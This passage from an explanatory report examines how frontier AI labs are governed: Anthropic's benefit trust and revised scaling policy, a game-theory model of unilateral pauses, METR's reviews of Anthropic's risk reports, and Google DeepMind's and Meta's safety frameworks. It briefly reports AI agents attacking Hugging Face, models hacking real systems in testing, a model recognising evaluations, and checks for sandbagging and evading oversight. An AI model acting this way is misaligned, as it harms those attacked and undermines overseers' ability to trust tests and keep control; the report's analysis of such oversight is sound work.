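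Otherwise, shareholders who dislike the delay can complain or sell. Anthropic has warned them that its structure could lead to decisions against their "short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests".

### If the founders and the trust disagree

Suppose the founders want to release a model that the trustees consider dangerous. The trustees can't order a delay, but they can put their case to the four directors they chose. If all four agree, they can outvote the other three and tell Amodei to wait, or replace him as chief executive. If any of the four side with Amodei, the trust can remove and replace them.

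All this takes time, because the trustees would have to learn about the problem, agree among themselves and possibly recruit new directors, while a company can release a model in a day. The trust is therefore better suited to correcting a pattern of bad decisions than to stopping a particular release. Bilanz reports that the trust can block important decisions, but the trustees have no authority over strategy, so in a case like this they would presumably have to act through the board.

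The founders could respond by asking employees to help them overrule the trust, or they could threaten to leave and take much of the staff with them. OpenAI's employees had no formal vote in November 2023, yet they forced the board to take Sam Altman back by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees can make the same threat, and they now have a vote too. Many own shares that might lose value in a long delay. But many joined Anthropic because of its reputation for caution, so the founders couldn't count on their support.

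The trustees might not be more cautious than the founders. Amodei was among the first AI chief executives to call for a slowdown in AI development, and the trustees have a duty to consider the benefits of AI as well as its dangers. The rules that make the trust financially independent of shareholders don't specify which risks it should take. If the founders wanted a long pause and the trust's directors thought it would do more harm than good, the same rules would let those directors overrule the founders.

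### If most of the founders leave

According to Lichtenberg, the Class F share ends once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the group for 90 days. Ya Libnan gives the threshold as two or fewer "co-founders or their successors". If successors count, the founders' group could keep control long after most of its original members have left.

When Class F ends, Class A shareholders will control the whole general vote and can elect three directors, and the trust will still elect four. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, because the company will no longer have a united group of founders to lead it or rally the staff.

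At that point the board will also divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, so only about a third of the seats will come up for election each year. Companies once widely used this arrangement to slow hostile takeovers, but most large American companies have abandoned it because it makes directors less responsive to shareholders. Anthropic already has four directors whom shareholders can't remove, so the change would matter most if the trust had lost its power.

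Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Class T share passes to someone with no commitment to the company's mission. Directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit, according to KSL. But no one on the public's side could replace them if they didn't give the public interest enough weight.

### What the designers wanted

John Morley, a law professor at Yale, and other designers of the trust argued for it in 2023 on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. They intended it to address the main weakness of a public benefit corporation, that the public has no power over its directors. Under their design, some directors are chosen by trustees who don't profit when the company does.

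The designers phased in the trust's power to elect directors. The trust was to elect one of five directors at first and eventually three, as time passed and Anthropic raised more money. Investors therefore had a majority while the company was small, and the trust would gain one as Anthropic's models became more powerful. The delay also gave the company time to find out whether the trustees were good at their job.

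A purpose trust holds the Class T share. It serves an aim, in this case Anthropic's public mission, rather than particular people. The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue trustees who neglect their duties, but the public can't easily do that. The designers therefore gave the right to enforce the trust to the company and to groups of shareholders who have held enough of its stock for long enough.

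That solves the legal problem, but it relies on shareholders to police the trustees who are supposed to keep them in check. A shareholder might sue trustees for being too cautious, but is less likely to sue them for being too permissive. OpenAI's charity answers to two attorneys general, who have no shares to protect. But the charity shares most of its directors with the company, whereas Anthropic set up its trust as a separate body. Neither lab has both public enforcement and fully separate overseers.

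### What critics doubt

Kevin Frazier, a specialist in AI and law at the University of Texas, calls the selection of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, who then gained the right to choose their successors. He thinks this could preserve the mission, because the founders picked people who believed in it, or it could make the trustees less independent of the founders. Only one of the original five trustees was left by October 2026, so the founders' early choices now matter less.

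Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and that description fits its current members. A group that could prevent fraud, replace a reckless chief executive and resist political pressure would be valuable at a company this powerful, but it wouldn't be enough to catch a subtle flaw in the evidence that a model is safe.

In early October, before the listing, the public could not read the trust agreement or a voting agreement that the trust had joined, which made the trust harder to judge. loops pointed out that the voting agreement might require the trust to appoint directors in a particular way. If it did, the trust might not have been free to choose the directors for its four seats.

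### Has the trust changed any decisions?

The trust's best-documented action is appointing directors. Anthropic publicly credited it with choosing Narasimhan in April 2026. The evidence that it chose Liddell is slightly weaker. Anthropic's announcement did not say that the trust had appointed him, but loops worked out that it must have because no other seat was available.

Trustees have also had a formal role in safety policy. Anthropic's October 2024 safety framework required the company to consult the trust before changing the framework, but this doesn't show that the trustees' opinion ever altered the text.

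Anthropic has given up some potential business by restricting access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and by choosing not to build image and video generators so that it could use its compute for research and safety. Ya Libnan reports both decisions from the company's filing and doesn't mention the trustees playing a part in either. The decisions are evidence of restraint by Anthropic's managers, possibly without any prompting from the trustees.

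No well-sourced account describes the trustees stopping a release, delaying one or demanding stronger safeguards, though they may have done so privately. But in February 2026, the month the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause, and any objections from the trustees did not prevent it.

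## Can a lab keep a promise to pause if its rivals carry on?

Anthropic was able to drop its promise to pause because the promise was part of a voluntary safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which its own board can change. It justified this by arguing that if a careful lab pauses and its rivals don't, the least careful lab sets the pace and the world may be less safe. That argument isn't obviously wrong, but a lab that cared only about money could make it too.

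### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic's first RSP, from September 2023, defined levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research institute GovAI. Anthropic made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe, but even then it would consult governments before loosening its rules.

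The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy kept the commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", as Anthropic later summarised it, but a footnote widened the exception. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, on the grounds that it would then be adding little to the total risk. It said it would openly admit doing so and press the US government to regulate.

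In 2025, Anthropic twice made its policy easier to meet. In March, it stopped promising to define the tests for each new safety level before it needed them. In May, eight days before it released its first model under stricter security rules, it decided those rules need not stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model. Anthropic argued that this change made little difference to the risk because few employees could steal the model.

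Anthropic completely rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The policy now has two lists, one of what Anthropic will do whatever other labs do, and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. In the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic writes of its industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The industry list is much more demanding. For example, Anthropic thinks that once AI can do most AI research by itself, every frontier lab should be able to argue convincingly that even a malicious chief executive couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe. On its own list, Anthropic mostly promises effort rather than results. It says it will fund ambitious security projects, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, and test its models' alignment systematically.

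Anthropic still promises to delay development in some circumstances, all of which depend on its rivals:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay until its own precautions match theirs |
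| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these cases covers a close race against at least one careless rival, which is when a promise to pause would be hardest to keep. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. It also admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

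"Highly capable" is also a demanding standard, and Anthropic itself decides whether a model meets it. A model qualifies if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has helped to double the pace of AI progress. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if the combined effect of more chips and better methods normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9). In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the second test measures the overall pace, so a model would not qualify if AI were doing a great deal of the research but progress stayed steady because other sources of growth had slowed.

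### Reports in place of the pause

The main replacement for the old promise is the risk report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report has to describe how Anthropic's models could cause a catastrophe, what the company has done to prevent that, how much risk remains, and why the company believes the benefits justify the risk. The chief executive and a designated safety officer approve the report and any decision to go ahead, and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

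The one important exception is that the board and the trust must both approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead rests largely on the claim that rivals' models would pose the danger anyway. This is the closest the trustees come to a veto. Since April 2026 they can also demand an outside review of a report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. But the board can rewrite all of these rules without the trust's approval, as long as it consults the trust first.

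Anthropic has also begun publishing safety roadmaps, which it describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". It says it will grade its own progress and try not to lower goals just because it has missed them.

Outsiders now learn more about Anthropic's reasoning than they did under the old policy, but it is harder for them to say the company has broken its word. A promise to explain gives staff, trustees and journalists something less definite to point to than a promise to stop, and it leaves the decision with the people who feel the commercial pressure most directly.

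An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Yet Anthropic concedes in its policy that the situation it fears, in which a careful lab pauses while reckless ones take over, "has not yet arisen". It dropped the promise before finding out how much it would lose by keeping it. That timing has some merit, because a company that expects to break a promise does better to withdraw it in advance than during a crisis. But anyone who had relied on the promise learned that Anthropic would keep it only until it expected doing so to harm the company.

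### METR's verdict on the August report

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered its models up to July. According to a security blogger's account of it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the danger from misalignment (models pursuing unintended aims) from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed that a gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

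Anthropic argued that misalignment posed little danger because its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to be severely misaligned in ways it had missed. It also claimed that if they were misaligned in this way, its monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

METR, one of the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack, reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage. They put much less weight on Anthropic's training methods and safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would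 have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

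They agree because the models' abilities are limited, and that is the one support for the safety case that is sure to weaken, since Anthropic is working to make its models more capable. Once the models are no longer so limited, the case will depend on the training and safeguards that METR found unconvincing. Under the 2023 policy, a lab in that position would have had to stop. Under the current one, Anthropic would have to describe the problem in a report, but the chief executive could still decide to continue. He would need the approval of the board and the trust if his case relied on comparisons with rivals.

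In November, METR looked more closely at the danger that AI might speed up AI research too much. Its reviewers again agreed, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but they thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's "early warning threshold" by mid-July. Anthropic gave METR far more access this time, but METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. That may well be a good reason, but it means competition limits the reports as well as the pause they replaced.

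### What other labs promise about their rivals

OpenAI made almost the opposite promise in its 2018 Charter. It said that if a careful rival that shared its values came close to building AGI, it would stop competing with that rival and help it instead. The company suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the rival succeeding within two years.

Anthropic worries about pausing and letting a careless lab take the lead, while OpenAI promised to give way to a careful one, so both positions could be right. The weakness of OpenAI's promise is that OpenAI decides which labs count as careful and how close they are. Anthropic is an obvious candidate, since it calls itself a safety-focused company and spent much of 2026 at or near the front of the field, but OpenAI has given no public sign that it has considered stepping aside for Anthropic.

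Other frameworks contain clauses that let a lab relax its precautions if its competitors do. The most detailed is in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025. Before lowering its safeguards in response to a rival's release, OpenAI must confirm that the danger has really changed, say publicly what it is doing, and judge that the change won't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It must also stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind said more vaguely in its February 2025 framework that its use of some safeguards might depend on whether other labs adopted similar ones. Under Meta's framework from the same month, a model reaches the highest threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so Meta could argue that its model did not qualify if a rival's already offered the same dangerous help.

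One lab's use of such a clause can trigger another's. Suppose one lab releases a dangerous model with no safeguards, a second weakens its own safeguards in response, and a third then cites the second. Each step might add only a little danger, and each lab could truthfully say that it was still more careful than the one it was responding to, but protection across the industry would end up much weaker. OpenAI's requirement to announce any change would at least make this visible.

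### An illustration: when would a careful lab pause alone?

A simple model with invented numbers helps show what the argument depends on. Two labs each decide whether to pause or race. The table shows one lab's commercial payoffs, and the other lab's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab pauses** | 3 | 0 |
| **Lab races** | 5 | 2 |

A lab that cares only about money will race whether or not its rival pauses. If the rival pauses, racing earns the lab 5 rather than 3, and if the rival races, it earns 2 rather than 0. If both labs reason this way, each earns 2, although each would have earned 3 if both had paused.

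Now suppose the lab has a mission to prevent harm, and subtracts an amount *h* for every lab that races, including itself.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab pauses** | 3 | 0 − *h* |
| **Lab races** | 5 − *h* | 2 − 2*h* |

Whatever its rival does, this lab earns 2 more by racing than by pausing, but racing also adds *h* to the harm it bears. So it pauses only if *h* exceeds 2. If *h* is 2.5, it pauses even when its rival carries on, because pausing leaves it with −2.5 and racing with −3.

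Anthropic's argument adds another cost. A lab that pauses alone leaves its rival in front, and a careless rival may be more dangerous there than it would be with a careful lab beside it. Call the extra danger *k*. Pausing alone is now worth −*h* − *k*, so the lab pauses against a racing rival only if:

−*h* − *k* > 2 − 2*h*, which means *h* − *k* > 2

With *h* at 2.5, the answer depends on *k*:

| Extra danger from the rival (*k*) | Value of pausing alone | Value of racing too | Best choice |
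|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.5 | −3 | Pause |
| 1 | −3.5 | −3 | Race |

A lab with *k* at 1 cares as much about harm as a lab with *k* at 0, and races only because it has a worse opinion of its rival. Racing therefore doesn't prove that a lab's concern is fake. But a lab that cared only about money would also race, and it would have a strong reason to claim that *k* was large.

Even if AI becomes more dangerous, the lab may still not pause alone. A powerful model does more damage in careless hands, so *k* may rise along with *h*. If *k* is always half of *h*, the lab won't pause alone until *h* passes 4. If *k* is always at least as large as *h*, the lab will never pause alone, no matter how dangerous AI becomes.

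The model leaves out many factors, including how long a pause lasts. A lab with a three-month lead can pause for three months without being overtaken, so *k* should be close to zero when the leader pauses briefly. Anthropic accepts this in its policy by promising to delay when it has a clear lead. Money is a smaller obstacle, because Anthropic could afford a six-month pause.

Anthropic and many of its critics agree that AI could cause a catastrophe and that racing makes this more likely. Most of the dispute over Anthropic's strategy is about the size of *k*, or how much worse things would be if Anthropic fell behind.

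### Anthropic's case for staying in front

Dario Amodei argues that if Anthropic dropped out, other developers would build powerful AI anyway, some less carefully and some under authoritarian governments. He adds that Anthropic would lose much of its ability to study the most capable models and to influence policy.

The other part is what Amodei (2026) calls the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice afterward. He thinks this works best when Anthropic is in the lead, because rivals pay more attention to a company that is beating them.

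There is some evidence for this influence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own safety frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's first RSP, and GovAI notes that such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But Anthropic was well behind OpenAI commercially in 2023, so its most influential safety idea, which then included a promise to pause, spread before it had the lead. Amodei acknowledges that a company can set an example from behind, though a less powerful one, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

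Amodei also points to choices that cost Anthropic money. He listed them in reply to Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, who had questioned what kind of company Anthropic had become. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the list, which includes supporting California's frontier AI law, filtering biological questions so aggressively that it annoys customers, delaying its Mythos model, and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. These choices are good evidence that Anthropic will give up some revenue for safety, but weaker evidence about *k*, because none of them required it to let a rival take the lead.

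### The critics' reply

Calvin's own list included the dropped pause, compute deals worth $500 billion, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. He also cited an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei defended the new RSP as necessary for flexibility, described the compute and research spending as ordinary business, and accepted that Anthropic could have handled some of the other matters better.

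Critics also cite Anthropic's stock-market filing. Mowshowitz interprets it to mean that the company's core plan is to have AI build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Amodei says this same process, recursive self-improvement, could outrun human control. If *k* is large, Anthropic can consistently fear the process and try to manage it first. But the plan surely pushes other labs to go faster as well, and estimates of *k* should include that pressure. If a pause by Anthropic would let its rivals slow down a little, *k* is smaller than Anthropic thinks, and could even be negative.

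On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories say that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement "yet races to build it first", has "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and lobbies for regulation that serves its own interests. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers cited the removal of the unilateral pause as an example of the weakened pledges. "Quietly" is unfair in this case, because Anthropic announced the decision on its website and explained it in the policy itself.

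*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart, the psychologist Steven Pinker and a co-founder of xAI. Nate Soares, who wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, signed, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed AI up. People with such different aims can agree that Anthropic's reputation is undeserved without agreeing on what the company should do instead. The breadth of the list shows how widely people distrust Anthropic, but it is little help in judging whether a pause would make anyone safer.

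The organisers acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are racing too. They single out Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company" and uses that reputation to attract money and staff. That is a serious complaint about honesty, but it doesn't address the argument about careless rivals.

METR's October review comes closer to an answer. If the best reason to trust Anthropic's models was that they weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, then Anthropic's greater care had not yet been shown to make them much safer than a competitor's. But METR did not compare labs, and a lab can fall well short of what METR wants while still being more careful than its rivals. The Hugging Face attack suggests that OpenAI had worse controls in July, but Anthropic's models also hacked real systems during testing. OpenAI then slowed its work on Astra, though only for a few weeks. On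 this evidence, the case for a large *k* looks fairly weak for Anthropic's closest American rivals. It may be stronger for a developer that publishes little about safety and faces no pressure to change, but only if that developer could overtake Anthropic during the pause.

### Calls to slow down together

In the illustration, the lab with *k* at 1 races if its rival races. If the rival pauses, the lab gets 3 for pausing and 2.5 for racing, so it pauses too. Two labs like this could get stuck racing and end up with −3 each, when a reliable agreement would have given them 3 each. Each lab needs to know that the other has really stopped, but they don't have to agree on which of them is more dangerous.

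On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed something similar in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer because AI was helping to build its successors. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. In January he had called the idea of substantially slowing AI untenable, but he now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, because current models were good enough for researchers to learn from them how misalignment arises.

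His plan has three steps:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, and has begun to work with such evaluators. The rest of the plan depends most on them, because a promise conditional on a rival's behaviour is useless if nobody can observe that behaviour.

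Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. At the UN Security Council on 23 September, Altman said that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, also reports his view that a company should train a model only if it has convincing reasons to think people can keep control of it. Taken literally, that is close to the promise Anthropic dropped in February. But Altman said this in a speech, and did not specify who would decide whether the reasons were convincing.

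Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that the industry should not police itself, and noted that Amodei was calling for a slowdown while his company was winning. A joint slowdown tends to protect whoever is ahead, and Amodei presented it as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In the illustration, both labs also earn more when they pause together than when they race. Competition law exists partly to stop companies from profiting by agreeing to hold back, which is one reason the second step needs government help, as Amodei acknowledged.

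By November Amodei was asking for legislation. His outline included compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A law that bound every American lab would remove most of the worry about domestic rivals, but not about foreign ones. Amodei still called a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop", but the company's current Responsible Scaling Policy contains no test for when it should reach that conclusion.

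## What restrains a lab owned by a large company or run by one controlling founder?

A joint slowdown of the kind Dario Amodei proposed would need Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to take part, and no charity or trust oversees any of them. Google DeepMind answers to the managers of Alphabet, Google's parent. Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at SpaceX, which owns xAI, can each outvote all their other shareholders. All three labs have published safety frameworks, but the executives who apply the frameworks can also change them.

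### DeepMind's attempt to become independent of Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. Google could supply far more money and compute than the founders could raise alone, but they didn't want a single company to control AGI. Before the sale, DeepMind and Google signed a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. 9to5Google, summarising an article in the magazine *1843*, reports that it gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI DeepMind built and stopped Google from unilaterally taking over DeepMind's intellectual property.

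Neither company has published the contract, so outsiders can't tell how it defined AGI or who would have decided whether DeepMind had built it. The names of the ethics board's members were also secret.

Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended an early meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX in 2015, and both backed the launch of OpenAI that December. Hassabis was angry that his guests had listened to DeepMind's plans and then used them, according to a book review of *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind. People who know enough to oversee a frontier lab often have interests in a competing one, and a lab that fears leaks has a reason to keep its overseers in-house.

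DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for a more independent legal form, proposing a partial spin-out and, separately, a structure that non-profit groups use. Alphabet ended the talks in late April 2021, according to Singh's *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (2021), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report. DeepMind instead got a review board made up mostly of Google executives.

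DeepMind had little to bargain with when it sought an unusual structure, because it had already sold all its shares. It lost £477 million in 2019, earned nearly all its revenue from other Alphabet companies, and had about £1.1 billion of debt that Alphabet forgave that year. Its founders could have resigned, but Google would have kept the company. OpenAI and Anthropic chose their unusual structures while they were small, so later investors had to accept them or negotiate changes.

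In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. Hassabis runs the combined lab and reports to Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive. The merger gave him more staff and compute, and made his lab responsible for the models in Google's main products.

### Who can stop a Gemini release

Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves releases of its models, according to Google (2026). The lab also has a Responsibility and Safety Council, and an AGI Safety Council that Legg leads. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes the AGI council's job as protecting against extreme risks from future AGI. Legg has serious expertise in such risks and was writing about them before he co-founded DeepMind. But he is an employee, and Google has not published any rule that lets his council overrule Pichai.

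Pichai answers to Alphabet's board, which answers to the shareholders. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, each hold roughly a quarter of the votes because they own shares that carry ten votes each. Outside shareholders could pass a resolution that one founder opposed if the other supported it, but they would struggle to pass one that both opposed. Alphabet therefore falls between a company with scattered owners and one with a single controller.

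Page and Brin have no duty to be more cautious than Pichai. Brin has returned to work on Gemini, Google's family of models. In February 2025 he told staff that the final race to AGI had begun and recommended working 60 hours a week.

### What Google promises, and where the promises stop

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) covers four kinds of danger: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs; and AI that speeds up AI research or escapes human control. Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Google tests each new frontier model before its first general release. It also sets an earlier alert threshold to flag when a later version may reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

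A model that reaches a critical level needs safeguards and a safety case, a written, evidence-based argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google's requirements depend on what it wants to do with the model.

| What the model can do | Before release outside Google | Before use inside Google | Before further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people cause severe harm with weapons, hacking or manipulation | Safeguards, a safety case and approval | Adequate security against theft | Adequate security against theft |
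| Greatly speed up or automate AI research | Safeguards, a safety case and approval | The same, if the use is high-risk | Adequate security against theft |

Under these rules, Google would have to stop training a dangerous model only if its security were too weak, and it may judge its security adequate if it matches what other companies use for similar models. Google also doesn't need a safety case to test a strong hacking model internally. OpenAI's models were in internal testing when they broke into Hugging Face. Google partly covers this gap with a lower threshold for models that understand their situation well enough to evade basic oversight. It assesses those models periodically, including how its own staff use them, and adds monitoring if it thinks the risk requires it.

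When Google decides whether a release is safe enough, it can consider that a rival already offers a similar model with weaker safeguards. It also weighs security against innovation. For a model that could greatly help with cyberattacks, it recommends fairly strong security but thinks anything stronger would probably hold back innovation too much, since defenders can use AI too. It recommends its strongest security for a model that could replace any of its AI research teams at about the same cost, and emphasises that the whole industry would have to adopt it. Anthropic reached a similar position in February 2026, when it separated its own promises from its advice to the industry.

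Google has published four versions of the framework since May 2024. The latest, from April 2026, adds thresholds for significant but less than severe harm, recommends better protection against insiders and well-funded criminals, and includes a one-paragraph section on governance. There, Google says responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated" but doesn't say who holds them. Elsewhere, it says "the appropriate governance function" decides whether the risk is acceptable. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, judged the new version better overall but called the governance section "thin", and noted that Google still relies on its own judgement with limited outside accountability.

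### The release of Gemini 4 Argon

In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available, in what it called an experimental release, about three weeks before it published any safety documentation. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking the promises about openness it had made in Seoul.

Google was more careful with Gemini 4 Argon, a model it designed for coding, office work and defence against hackers. It announced the model on 30 September 2026 as "rolling out soon" (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*) and gave it to cybersecurity defenders first (Riley, 2026, *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*). Defenders with early access can find and repair flaws before attackers have the same tool.

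Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) followed in October and runs to more than 90 pages. It covers independent testing for weapons, hacking and manipulation, and examines whether the model noticed tests or deliberately did badly on them. Google also looked for cheating and actions beyond what users had asked. It concluded that AI was automating some parts of AI research but not significantly speeding up the whole process. Outsiders would find that conclusion hard to check, because Google holds the best evidence of how fast its research is moving.

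Google also tested how well its safeguards resist attempts to trick the model into helping with weapons or hacking, and it stated the key assumptions behind its assessment of whether people could lose control of the model. This is useful because critics can dispute the assumptions without access to the tests.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, so Google could not have kept everything private, but its report goes well beyond a summary. A lab can evidently be open about safety without a charity or trust requiring it. A finding serious enough to delay a major product would be a harder test, and Google has not publicly described a case in which its safety councils insisted on a delay that its product managers opposed.

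### Meta: one person with a majority

Zuckerberg is Meta's chair and chief executive. He holds about 61% of the votes, so he could defeat a resolution on AI safety even if every other shareholder supported it. His votes also let him replace directors who argue with him.

Meta has shown that it can give an outside body real power. In 2020 it set up the Oversight Board, a group of experts paid through a trust, and promised to follow its rulings on whether individual posts should stay on Facebook and Instagram. The board has no say over which AI models Meta releases, and Zuckerberg has not created an equivalent for them.

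Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta lets the company change direction quickly. After Llama 4, Meta's April 2025 family of models, disappointed many developers, he rebuilt the company's AI organisation as Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta paid $14.3 billion for a large stake in Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the new lab. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) describes the deal as a way to recruit Wang and the best people from Scale's safety and evaluation team. It also reports that Meta offered some researchers hundreds of millions of dollars each. Shareholders who thought this spending reckless had no recourse except to sell their shares.

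Meta's first safety framework, from February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached the highest threshold if it couldn't reduce the danger, and to keep a model at the second-highest threshold inside the company until it had done so. In April 2026 Meta replaced this with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls "significantly updated and more rigorous". The main addition is loss of control, the danger that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. This brings Meta closer to the other large Western labs, which already covered it.

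Meta published the new framework on the same day as Muse Spark, the first model from the rebuilt lab, so outsiders had no chance to comment on the rules before Meta used them. According to Fortune (2026), Meta said the model had undergone extensive evaluation under the framework and matched Llama 4 Maverick's abilities with less than a tenth of the compute. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that a near-final version of Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model it had studied. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Meta investigated, found some evidence of this effect in a small number of tests, and decided it was no reason to delay the release.

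### Meta stops giving its best model away

Meta had been the leading American advocate of open weights, which means letting anyone download a model's trained parameters. In July 2024 Zuckerberg argued that this made AI safer, because more people could inspect the models and no single company would control them. But a release can't be undone. People who have the parameters can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't see what they do with the model or cut them off.

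A year later Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", citing new safety concerns, according to Built In's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs*. Meta kept Muse Spark's parameters private but said it hoped to open future versions.

Meta's shift from openness to secrecy probably reduced the risk from misuse, and it fits Zuckerberg's stated concern. It also suited Meta commercially, because the company was spending heavily on researchers and compute, and competitors can copy or build on an open model for free. We can't tell from the decision which reason mattered more. Zuckerberg had the power to choose openness in 2024 and secrecy in 2026, and he could change his mind again without anyone's approval.

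A court case about teenagers offers some evidence of what happens when Mark Zuckerberg disagrees with Meta's safety staff. In January 2026, Reuters reported on internal Meta documents that New Mexico's attorney general had filed in the case. According to the documents, safety staff warned in early 2024 against letting minors use romantic chatbot characters. Zuckerberg wanted explicit conversations blocked for younger teenagers, but he favoured looser limits than staff had proposed and rejected parental controls. Meta accused the state of selecting documents misleadingly. Also in January 2026, it suspended teenagers' access to the characters while it built a version with parental controls.

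Meta's framework doesn't cover this kind of harm, and Zuckerberg might listen more closely to a warning about biological weapons. But nobody inside Meta could overrule him in either case. In the chatbot case, Meta made the change almost two years after its staff's warnings, when it was facing lawsuits and bad publicity.

### xAI: from benefit corporation to part of SpaceX

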